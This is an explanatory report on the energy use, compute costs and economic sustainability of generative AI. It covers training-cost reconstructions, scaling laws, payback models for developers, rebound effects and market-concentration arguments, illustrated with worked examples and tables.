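# Energy use, compute costs and the long-run sustainability of generative AI

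## What generative AI costs and what would make it unsustainable

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, video or computer code in response to a request. It runs on a model, a very large set of numbers (called parameters or weights) that a computer has adjusted over many examples until the output becomes useful. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all use such models. Making a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review by an international group of experts, and the price has risen with each generation. Most models lose their lead to a better one within months. It is uncertain whether companies can keep paying for replacements, and whether chip factories and power grids can expand fast enough to support them. Even if they can, it is unclear how many companies, universities and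 countries could still take part.

### How developers make a model, and what they pay for

Before the main training run, developers collect and clean data, then train small or partial models to find out which data, designs and settings work. Many of these experiments fail. In the main run, tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators (chips for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs) process the data and adjust the model's parameters for weeks or months. The resulting model has broad knowledge but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on worked examples and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces whatever led to good answers. After release, the finished model is run to answer prompts or carry out tasks. This is called inference, and it requires new computation for every answer.

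Experiments take up a large share of the computing used to develop a model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) provides the best public record, covering the whole development of Olmo 3, a family of models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Training and development took 8.34 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). Trials, comparisons and failed runs used 82% of that, and the final runs, including tuning, used the other 18%. Experiments took so much because each stage has its own settings to get right, and developers keep adding stages. An earlier project by the same group, with a simpler process, spent only about half its computing on development.

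Olmo 3 is small by commercial standards, but it is probably not a special case. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, measured money rather than chip-hours. They found that final runs made up about 10% of spending on research compute (all the computing a company uses to develop models rather than serve them) at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, also Chinese. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

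A developer pays for experiments, the final training run and tuning once per model, however many people use it. It pays for inference each time someone uses the model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's computing power and finances, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's development and inference costs were about equal in 2025.

The distinction between the one-off cost of developing a model and the recurring cost of inference is blurry, for two reasons. A company that has to replace its model every few months pays the "one-off" cost repeatedly, so it is effectively a recurring cost too. And the cost of inference is mostly the cost of machines bought in advance. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Even if the purchase price were amortised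 (spread) over ten years, longer than anyone expects the chips to stay competitive, it would come to $3.8 billion a year, about four times the operating bill. Most of what a user pays for an answer therefore goes towards the purchase price of the chips, and electricity is a much smaller part.

### Units

Developers measure the computation used in training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. A person with pen and paper can do about one a second, according to the US Department of Energy. Nvidia's H100, the chip analysts use as a standard for comparison, can do up to about 989 trillion a second. A person would need about 31 million years to do what the chip can do in one second. When a company owns several types of chip, analysts convert the total to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing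 power.

Use of a model is measured in tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, so a 300-word letter is about 400 tokens. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, also generate tokens the user never sees, and OpenAI charges for those too. In training, the reasoning versions of Olmo 3 generated more than 10,000 tokens per attempt on average, the length of a long magazine article.

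Electricity needs two kinds of unit. Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity at a given moment, in watts; energy is the amount it uses over a period, in watt-hours. They differ as speed differs from distance. A 40-watt bulb that burns for five hours uses 200 watt-hours, in the example from EIA's *Measuring electricity*, a guide by the statistical agency for energy in the United States. The larger units follow from household use. An average US home consumes about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, according to EIA's *Energy use in homes*, which is a steady draw of about 1.2 kilowatts. So:

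- A megawatt (a million watts) of power supplies about 830 such homes.
- A gigawatt (a thousand megawatts) is the output of a large nuclear plant, as Quartz (2026) notes in an article on five AI sites due to reach that size in 2026.
- A terawatt-hour (a trillion watt-hours) of energy covers about 95,000 homes for a year. A one-gigawatt site running flat out uses almost nine of them annually.

People often confuse power with energy, even in good publications. *Explained* (Zewe, 2025), an MIT News introduction to AI's environmental impact, gives the world's data-centre consumption in 2022 as 460 "terawatts", which should be terawatt-hours. A steady 460 terawatts would be more than a hundred times the world's electricity use.

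### The chain of firms

Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design accelerators. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures chips to such designs, and companies such as Samsung and SK hynix supply the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, memory makes up 63% of the component cost of an AI chip.

The main buyers are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run cloud data centres at the largest scale. Meta builds at a similar scale, mainly for itself. Newer companies known as "neo-clouds", such as CoreWeave and Nebius, specialise in renting out accelerators. All these firms build or lease their data centres and arrange the power.

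Frontier developers train the most capable models. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to parent companies that own enormous amounts of hardware, but they have to share it. Google sells computing to Anthropic and also competes with it, and SpaceX, which trains its own models, has begun renting capacity to both.

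Some developers publish their models' parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them. DeepSeek, Z.ai and the Allen Institute have released these open-weight models. The developer doesn't pay for the inference other people run on its model, and doesn't necessarily earn anything from it.

The businesses, universities and governments that deploy models are at the end of the chain. They can pay a developer by the token or run an open-weight model on machines they rent or own. Governments also help to pay for data centres, and at least 37 US states offered tax incentives for them in late 2025.

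In this chain, users pay developers, who pay cloud companies, who pay chip makers. Shortages spread in the opposite direction, from chip makers down to users. A university with no interest in frontier AI can pay more for a server because hyperscalers have bought up the memory.

### Three meanings of "sustainable"

Arguments about whether AI is sustainable often go wrong because the parties mean different things by the word.

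*Physical* sustainability is about power, water and emissions. All data centres together used slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics. The difficulty is getting a very large supply to one place quickly, and from clean sources, rather than a global shortage of electricity. Noman Bashir, a researcher whom Zewe interviewed, argued that at the current pace of construction most of the new electricity has to come from fossil fuels. The IEA expects data-centre emissions to double, to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would still be about 2% of the electricity sector's total. Water use depends heavily on the site. Bashir cited an estimate of two litres of cooling water per kilowatt-hour, but the data centre where Olmo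 3 was trained recycled its cooling water in a closed loop. Morrison and colleagues attributed all the operational water use there to the power plants.

Financial sustainability means that revenue eventually covers cost. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats this separately from environmental and engineering limits, as the question of whether anyone can sustain the economic cost of further scaling over several orders of magnitude, and for how long. Young industries often lose money for years, so a current loss doesn't settle whether generative AI is financially sustainable.

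*Structural* sustainability means that enough parties can still build and deploy models. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) warns that rising training costs can confine serious experimentation to organisations with large computing budgets. Open-weight models help only partly, since researchers still need chips, storage and engineers to reproduce or extend them. There is no agreed number for "enough", which makes structural sustainability the hardest of the three to test.

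Generative AI could pass any one of these tests and still fail another. In the second quarter of 2025, an estimated $98 billion of US data-centre projects were blocked or delayed because they lacked permission to build, although they had backers. The IEA describes local opposition over the environment and electricity prices as growing in this period. Conversely, a finished data centre can have a grid connection and working chips but no tenant who can pay, and senior officials in China have warned against this kind of overinvestment. Openness can also survive without profit, since a nonprofit made Olmo 3 without needing revenue, partly on a US government supercomputer. Finally, two or three companies could run profitably on clean power while everyone else rented from them on whatever terms they set. The industry would then pass the physical and financial tests but fail the structural one.

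### The mismatch of speeds

The central worry is that models go out of date within months and chips within years, while the grids and power plants that supply their electricity take longer to build.

For models, the clearest evidence is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for about a year from March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024. *Scrapyard AI* (2026) calls the pattern "accelerated obsolescence", and Bashir goes further and says the energy spent on earlier versions is wasted. That seems too strong, because a model that has lost first place can still earn money. Developers can also update it without repeating the most expensive stage of training, or train a new model on its outputs. But they have less time to charge a premium for it as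 the best model available.

Chips age more slowly. Performance per chip has improved about 1.6-fold a year, according to the Epoch AI research that ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* describes. At that rate a four-year-old chip does roughly a sixth of the work of a new one. It still runs, but it takes up space and power that a newer chip could put to better use. (Newer chips also tend to cost more and draw more power, so an old chip's value need not fall as steeply as its relative speed.)

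Buildings and grids take even longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* tracks the largest AI data centers from the start of construction, and the IEA collects data on waiting times for the equipment that supports them.

| Process | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A model's stay at the top of the index (median) | 7 weeks | The Decoder |
| Doubling of performance per chip | 18 months | ITPro |
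| Very large data centre, from start of construction to 1 gigawatt | 1 to 3.6 years | Epoch AI |
| New chip factory | 2 years | IEA |
| Delivery of a transformer | 2 to 3 years | IEA |
| Delivery of a gas turbine | 5 years | IEA |
| Grid connection, in many jurisdictions | up to 5 to 10 years | IEA |

The World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a similar range for grid connections, four to ten years. If a developer applies today and waits five years, then at the recent pace about 35 models will have led the index in the meantime, and a new chip will do about ten times the work of a current one. The building may not suit the new chips either, because AI servers are drawing more power for their size. This power density rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects a further fourfold rise by 2027.

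Generating power on site avoids some of the wait for a grid connection, but it is expensive. The IEA calculates that a data centre running on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, and buyers also have to wait for gas turbines.

Infrastructure that is slow to build can still be a sound investment, because a grid connection or substation can serve later models and any company's chips. The risk is that utilities and lenders commit for decades based on a few years of observed demand. Slow construction also limits how far the industry can overbuild, and the IEA thinks bottlenecks have made the most aggressive near-term forecasts less likely.

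### What the evidence can reveal

Companies keep most of the relevant figures private, so researchers approach them from several directions.

Economic models calculate what follows from assumed rates of growth in cost, revenue or capability. They are good for finding which assumptions matter, but they can't show that the assumptions are true.

Cost reconstructions estimate a bill that the developer hasn't published. Denain and Wu use this formula:

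cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on H100-class chips costs about $1.2 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 per chip-hour, but about $5.6 million at 15% utilisation and $3 per chip-hour. Both pairs of values lie within the ranges that Denain and Wu consider plausible for the main stage of training. Cost estimates reconstructed this way are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

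Energy measurements come closer to direct observation, but few are fully direct. Morrison and colleagues recorded the power draw of each GPU at intervals of less than a second, then multiplied by 1.74 to account for the other computing equipment and by 1.2 to account for the building. More than half of their energy total comes from those two multipliers. Electricity statistics cover far more sites, but it is hard to separate AI from other computing in them. They also have gaps. The IEA, for example, had to infer the electricity use of Amazon's data centres from figures on water.

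Company accounts give firm financial figures, but in categories the company chooses. Z.ai's filing, for example, reports the computing services the company bought for research but doesn't separate out the cost of machines it owns. Loan terms and market prices reflect the expectations of lenders and investors, which can change quickly. The market value of the neo-clouds rose 110% between March and October 2025, but they had lost nearly all of that gain by February 2026.

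Counts of chips and data centres show who has computing power. Epoch AI bases some of its counts on satellite images and permits, estimating a site's capacity from its cooling equipment. These estimates can be off by a factor of two in either direction. Surveys can cover universities and smaller firms that satellite images would miss, but the results depend on who answers. Case reports describe a single developer that caught up, rented out its spare capacity or gave up. They can show that something is possible and suggest why it happened, but not how common it is.

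## Economic models of rising training costs

Developers can keep replacing their AI models only if a bigger training budget buys a real improvement and customers pay enough for it before the next replacement is due. Researchers and company executives have described both conditions with simple economic models. These show which quantities matter and at what values the business is no longer viable, but they can't forecast the industry.

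### What more computation buys

During its main training run, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts: the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how loss depends on a model's size and the amount of data. They fitted this formula:

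L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow. Training compute, C, is about 6ND FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size against training data.

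The fitted exponents were a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Since they are close, the best use of a larger budget is to increase model size and data in roughly equal proportion. The reducible loss then falls as C to the power −ab/(a + b), which is −0.154. Using ten times the computation cuts this loss by 30%, and halving it takes about 90 times as much.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) models training loss as L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7, where C is training computation in FLOP. For a budget of 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, the loss is 1.92, of which 0.22 is reducible. A tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss to 1.85. A second tenfold increase requires ten times as much additional computation as the first and lowers the loss only to 1.81.

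Hoffmann and colleagues used that budget to train Chinchilla, the model they built to test their formula. An earlier scaling law, published by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, had recommended using most of any extra computation to make models larger. Developers had followed it; Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used the same amount of computation as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. It beat Gopher on a large range of tasks and was much cheaper to run.

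The formula has held up well. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) traced the disagreement with the 2020 law to details such as a warm-up phase too long for small models, and got results close to Hoffmann's with better settings. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that different ways of counting parameters give totals that differ by up to 15.2%, but that this doesn't meaningfully change the conclusions. Small corrections to the exponents wouldn't change the economics much. If both exponents were 0.36, a tenfold budget would cut the reducible loss by 34% instead of 30%.

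The way developers allocate computation has changed more. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers now train small models on far more data than that, because a small model costs less each time someone uses it. Longer reasoning, in contrast, uses more computation per answer to get better answers. Gundlach and colleagues adopt the hypothesis that training and inference computation are interchangeable, so that doubling the first and halving the second leaves performance unchanged. Diminishing returns would then apply to both.

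Reinforcement learning is harder to account for because the formula describes how well a model predicts a fixed body of text, whereas a model that learns from its own attempts can pick up skills the text doesn't contain. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their argument still holds for models trained this way. The 30% figure is therefore a good guide to the main training run, but it is doubtful whether it applies to what a whole development budget buys in 2026.

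### A payback model

Suppose a model costs F to develop. In the next period it earns mF, after the cost of running it, while the company spends gF on its successor. Then:

profit on the model = (m − 1)F

company's cash flow in that period = (m − g)F

If m is greater than 1 but less than g, every model pays for itself and the company still loses money.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a hypothetical company on the podcast Cheeky Pint in 2025. The company spends $100 million on a model and earns $200 million from it the following year, while spending $1 billion on its successor. Here m is 2 and g is 10. The first model makes a profit of $100 million, but the company spends $800 million more than it earns that year. The table continues the example at the same ratios, with development costs assumed to level off in year 4.

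| Year | Earned by the last model | Spent on the next model | Cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 3 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |
| 4 | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion |

The surplus in year 4 exceeds the combined losses of the previous three years, so a company can report record losses and still be a reasonable investment.

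The risk is concentrated in the newest model, which accounts for 90% of the $11.1 billion the company has spent on development by the end of year 3. The two earlier models made a combined profit of $1.1 billion, so the $10 billion model must still earn $8.9 billion for the company to break even. Earlier profits offer little protection if the next model earns too little. Outside investors must also cover a shortfall that grows tenfold with each new model, and would need to find $80 billion in year 4 if costs kept rising.

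*How to think about AI company finances* (Lee, 2026) defends this pattern with an imaginary coffee chain. Each shop loses money for about a year and then turns a profit, but the chain opens so many new shops that its total losses keep growing. Once expansion slows, the chain is large and profitable. Amazon had its first full-year profit nine years after it was founded.

The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison makes AI companies look better than they should. A coffee shop keeps most of its customers when the chain opens another one across town, while an old AI model loses them to its successor or a competitor. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this point to Amodei in February 2026, saying a company that stopped training would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins. Amodei agreed that training the next model is a big part of the business. He expects the cost of each new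 model to level off eventually, because computing power is tripling every year and the economy can't keep up.

### When the scheme fails

The multiple m depends on how long customers use the model and how much it costs to serve them:

m = (monthly revenue × months in use × gross margin) ÷ F

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, here mostly inference. If the $200 million in Amodei's example is revenue spread evenly over a year, the result is sensitive to both.

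| Change to the example | m | Profit on the $100 million model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | +$100 million |
| Inference takes half the revenue | 1 | 0 |
| Customers leave after 4 months | 0.67 | −$33 million |
| Both | 0.33 | −$67 million |

In the 2026 interview, Amodei gave a version that includes inference costs. In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run and brings in $4 billion, so m is 3, while its successor costs $10 billion to train. He stressed that the numbers were only illustrative.

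Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, tested the claim on GPT-5, which was OpenAI's flagship for four months. They estimate that OpenAI's products earned a gross profit of about $2 billion in those four months, and that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before launch. That makes m about 0.4. At the same rate of profit, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to pay for itself. They acknowledge that the choice of which research to count is somewhat arbitrary, and some of that research will also benefit later models. But GPT-5 would have broken even only if 40% or less of the spending was attributable to it, and the estimate already excludes spending before April 2025.

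Slower revenue growth can make the scheme fail even if no model loses its customers early. Suppose development costs rise tenfold per generation but earnings rise only fivefold. The $100 million model earns $200 million, the $1 billion model earns $1 billion, and the $10 billion model earns $5 billion. The ratio of earnings to development cost, m, falls from 2 to 0.5 in two generations. The scaling law gives some reason to expect this, since customers would have to pay ten times as much for each successive 30% cut in a shrinking quantity. But the formula for loss doesn't determine what people will pay, and they might pay that much because a small fall in loss can make the difference between a model that can finish a job and one that can't.

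Companies also have to order computing power a year or two before they know what demand will be. Amodei told Patel that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion a year of computing expecting tenfold growth, revenue of $800 billion would bankrupt it. From his starting figure of $10 billion a year, revenue that grew fivefold annually for two years would reach only $250 billion.

A company can survive a smaller overestimate of demand. In another of Amodei's examples, a company spends $100 billion a year on computing and uses half of it for inference, which brings in $150 billion of revenue and leaves a $50 billion profit. Each dollar spent on inference brings in three dollars, so the company breaks even when customers use a third of its computing capacity. It can therefore withstand demand a third below plan, but would lose money if demand were only a quarter of the planned level.

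### Efficiency and the rebound effect

Revenue can grow while prices fall, provided customers buy enough extra. The same response determines what happens to energy use:

total energy = number of tasks × energy per task

Economists call the percentage rise in use for each 1% fall in price the elasticity of demand. Suppose better chips cut both the price and the energy of a task to a tenth. With an elasticity of 0.5, people run about three times as many tasks and total energy falls by 68%. With an elasticity of 1, they run ten times as many and total energy stays the same. At 1.3, they run about 20 times as many and total energy doubles. Growth in use that offsets part or all of a saving is called the rebound effect. When it more than offsets the saving, it is known as the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's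 use of coal.

Revenue is the number of tasks multiplied by the price, so in this example it doubles in exactly the case where energy use doubles. Developers who count on lower prices to bring in more money are therefore counting on the Jevons paradox. (They could also earn more by offering better models, which would raise demand at any given price.)

A saving in electricity alone should cause a much smaller rebound. By Epoch AI's figures, all operating costs together make up only about 19% of a data centre's total cost over ten years. If halving the energy per task halved all of these operating costs, the price would fall by about 10%. Even with an elasticity of 1.3, use would grow by only 14%, and total energy use would still fall by 43%. Chips that do more work for the same purchase price are more likely to cause a large rebound.

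It is also hard to keep the "task" constant. A reasoning model may use less energy per token than an older model but more per question, because it writes many more tokens. Rising use does not prove that efficiency caused the increase. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reports that total spending keeps rising even as chips become more efficient. The paradox predicts this, but it would also happen if demand were growing quickly for other reasons.

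### Why costs rise with competition

A company can't resell a failed training run, so economists would call the money spent on it a sunk cost. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), John Sutton distinguished sunk costs that technology imposes, such as the cost of the smallest workable factory, from "endogenous" ones that firms choose in order to beat each other, such as advertising and research. Endogenous sunk costs tend to grow with the market, because a bigger market makes a lead in quality more valuable and firms spend more to get it.

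In a textbook model, n identical firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and customers spend a fixed total S. Each firm earns S/n² before its sunk cost F, and new firms enter until that profit only just covers F. The number of firms is therefore √(S/F). With $90 billion of spending and a sunk cost of $10 billion, the market supports three firms. If spending quadruples and F stays the same, it supports six. But if competition also pushes F up to $40 billion, it still supports only three, and a newcomer needs four times as much money to enter. Training runs look like this second case, since developers spend ten times as much on each model because they expect their rivals to, not because the technology requires it.

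Amodei appealed to the same textbook model, named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, when he told Patel that a few firms wouldn't compete their profits down to zero. In this version, though, three firms have a gross margin of 33%, and a margin above 50% would require fewer than two firms. Amodei assumes a margin above 50%, so he must also rely on his other argument, that AI models differ enough for customers to prefer one over another.

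*Up the Stack*, an essay on AI companies' business models, describes models as largely undifferentiated and switching costs as low. It predicts that competition will push the price of inference towards marginal cost, the cost of serving one more request. The margin on each request would then approach zero, and no developer would recover the cost of training. *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) reaches almost the opposite result. In its model, a small lead in capability lets the leader set a price that rivals can't match and take the market. In either case the second-place developer earns little, so developers have good reason to keep spending.

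### Concentration or convergence

Two well-known papers draw opposite lessons from all this about who will have access to AI.

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) predicts that the market for the best models will tend towards natural monopoly, in which one producer can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. Because development is a one-off cost, a developer's average cost falls as it gains customers. If the leading developer spends as much on development as on inference, a rival with the same development costs but a tenth of the use would have an average cost 5.5 times as high. Vipra and Korinek add that one model can serve many industries, and that chips, data and experienced engineers are scarce.

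The prediction assumes that development costs stay large relative to inference costs. If reasoning made inference three times as expensive as development, the same rival's cost disadvantage would fall from 5.5 times to 3.25 times. The prediction also assumes that customers want the best model available. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among models behind the frontier, where computing is cheaper and more engineers have the necessary skills.

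No monopoly has appeared so far. The revised version of *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) treats greater concentration as a future possibility, and Korinek's article for INET, an economics institute, describes fierce competition among technology giants and startups. The lead has changed often since then, which is evidence against a single winner but compatible with a small group of rich companies taking turns in the lead.

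Gundlach and colleagues argue that the advantage of spending more on training will fade. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on a training run with one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4 times a year and algorithms that improve 2.8 times, so even the poorer developer's effective computation grows almost fourfold annually. In their formula, the gap in loss between the two peaks at 0.20 after about three years. It falls to 0.09 by year ten, when the richer developer spends about $340 million on a run, and to 0.01 by year 20. By then the richer developer would be spending roughly the output of the world economy, so its spending has to stop growing well before that, but they find that an earlier stop makes little difference to the gap.

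People who only want to use a model should catch up faster than those who want to train one. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the size of model a fixed budget can run grows ninefold a year. Their market data fit this expectation, as models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come very close to the best models on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. When they instead compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training cost, the data were inconclusive, and the gap seemed constant or growing. The evidence is therefore stronger for wider access to finished models than for small developers being able to build their own.

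The argument for small developers also depends on shared progress. If leading companies keep their best methods secret, a developer with little money must find its own. The $1,000 in the model does not cover experiments, and experiments took up most of the computing used to develop Olmo 3.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a reply from the same research group at MIT, shows that whether the gap between rich and poor developers closes depends on how one measures capability. If the measure has an upper limit, such as 100% on a test, the gap must eventually close. If it has no limit, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation, which is extremely slow.

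Two models can have nearly the same accuracy per step but differ widely in the length of job they can finish. If a single wrong step ruins a job, a model with a 1% error rate per step has an even chance of finishing a job of 69 steps, and one with a 0.5% error rate has an even chance of finishing 138. If both error rates fall by a factor of 100, accuracy per step rises to 99.99% and 99.995%, but the better model has an even chance of finishing about 13,900 steps and the other only about 6,900. A programmer who checks the work every few hours would hardly notice the difference, but one who wants to hand over a whole project would pay more for the better model.

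Fogelson and colleagues expect some fields to be concentrated and others to be open to many developers. They also warn that frontier models may pull ahead for a long time before any convergence. Where customers reward only the best performer, as in a contract that goes to a single bidder, a tiny lead can be worth as much as a large one.

The answer also affects whether training costs keep rising. When a cheap model is good enough, a frontier developer earns money from its lead only briefly, and m falls. Fogelson and colleagues note that spending can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify it, as it had up to then. If customers became satisfied with cheaper models for most kinds of work, the leading developers would have less money to train new models, and the gap in computing power could begin to shrink.

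## Reconstructed costs of training runs and data centres

The payback model depends on F, the cost of developing a model, which developers rarely publish. Outside researchers estimate it from what they can learn about how many chips a developer used, for how long, and at what price. Their estimate for any single model can be wrong severalfold. Their findings on how fast costs are growing, and that most of the money goes to hardware, are more reliable.

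### How to reconstruct the cost of a run

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for later estimates. It covers models that ranked among the ten largest by training computation at release, with 45 in the first version and 41 in the revised one. Both versions estimate that the cost of the final training run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and the revised version gives a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

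Their main method has four steps:

1. Find the price of the chip and scale it up to an installed system. The rest of the server multiplies the price by about 1.64, and networking between servers by another 1.23, so a $15,000 chip costs about $30,000 installed.
2. Reduce that value for age. New chips offer more performance per dollar every year, so the method assumes that a one-year-old chip is worth 72% of its purchase price.
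3. Charge the run for the value its chips lose while it lasts. This is the value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 (the hours in a year) × 0.32.
4. Add electricity: chip-hours × rated power of the server per chip × the share of that power it really draws × overhead for cooling and power distribution × the price of electricity. The share is 75% for GPUs and 43% for Google's TPUs. The overhead is 1.1 at hyperscalers and 1.25 elsewhere.

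By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, the most of any model in the study, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million. Buying the hardware for GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million, 20 times as much, because the training run used only a small part of the chips' working life. A company that can't rent the hardware has to pay the full purchase price.

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of experiments and research staff for four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Computing hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total, staff (including equity) 29% to 49%, and energy 2% to 6%. The staff figures are rough. For three of the models, the researchers counted the people named on the paper and assumed that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their working time on the model, at about $330,000 a year for full-time work.

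The staff share has probably fallen since, because experiments have become so expensive. The study assumed that a model's total computation was about 2.2 times that of its final training run, but for Olmo 3 the ratio was more than five. Epoch AI's breakdown of company accounts for 2025 also points to a lower share. Staff accounted for 25% of combined spending on staff and research compute at the Chinese developer MiniMax and 28% at its compatriot Z.ai, even with employees outside research included.

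### How wrong the estimates can be

For a model trained on GPUs, the true cost could be from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, which for GPT-4 means $12 million to $160 million. The range for TPUs is wider, 0.2 to 5 times, because Google doesn't sell them, so they have no market price. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a TPU v4 cost about $2,200 to make and that a GPU of equal performance would have sold for about $12,100. They used a figure between the two, about $5,200.

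They could compare their estimates with reported costs for only two models, and their preferred method underestimated both. For OPT-175B, the developers' log implies a cost of $1.98 million, but the preferred method gave $700,000. A simpler method, which multiplies chip-hours by the price of renting a chip in the cloud, gave $1.5 million. For BLOOM, an open model from an international research project, the preferred method was closer and the rental method's estimate was too high.

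The growth rate is more reliable than any single cost estimate, since an error that affects every model equally doesn't change the trend. Estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average but grew at almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year. Changing the depreciation assumptions moved the average cost by 10% to 15% and hardly affected growth. Leaving out the models trained on TPUs had a larger effect, raising growth to about threefold a year.

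### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days on 100,000 accelerators. Each accelerator costs $40,000, lasts four years and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. Electricity costs $70 per megawatt-hour.

hardware = 100,000 × $40,000 × (100 days ÷ 1,461 days) ≈ $274 million

electricity = 100,000 × 1.4 kW × 2,400 hours × $0.07 per kWh ≈ $24 million

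Electricity is 8% of the two together. The total depends a good deal on how the developer accounts for the chips, but the electricity share stays small:

| How the developer pays for the chips | Total cost | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|
| Buys them and spreads the price evenly over four years | $298 million | 8% |
| Buys them new and depreciates them as Cottier and colleagues do | $377 million | 6% |
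| Rents them at $2 per chip-hour, electricity included | $480 million | 5% |

Doubling the price of electricity would raise the first total by $24 million, while replacing the chips after three years instead of four would raise it by $91 million. A developer therefore has more reason to worry about how soon its chips become obsolete than about its electricity rate.

The developer still has to get 140 megawatts of electricity for this run at one site, about as much as 116,000 US homes use. Without it, $4 billion of chips sit idle and lose $2.7 million in value every day. Paying three times the normal price for power would add $47 million to the cost of the run, which is less than the developer would lose by waiting 18 days for a grid connection. This is why electricity can limit how fast companies build even when it is a small part of the bill, and why they accept expensive power. According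 to Epoch AI, xAI (now SpaceXAI) seems to have trained Grok 4 mainly on electricity from mobile gas turbines.

### The costliest runs since GPT-4

Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the largest training run in Epoch AI's public records. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100 chip-hours, about the same as the worked example, and cost $490 million. It calculated the cost once from rental prices and once from depreciation and electricity, and got the same result. Both calculations use the same number of chip-hours, which rests on vague public statements by xAI, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent estimates would give. At the assumed prices, electricity would have cost between $25 million and $62 million, or 5% to 13% of the total.

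Estimates of the run's emissions differ even more. Epoch AI estimates 154,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, while Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*, a summary of the university's annual report on AI, gives 72,816 tonnes.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from early 2025, probably cost slightly less to train than Grok 4. Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a run of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Using all the low values gives a cost of $130 million, and using all the high values gives $1.2 billion. Errors in the three inputs would probably partly cancel, so the middle of that range, around $400 million, is much more likely than either end.

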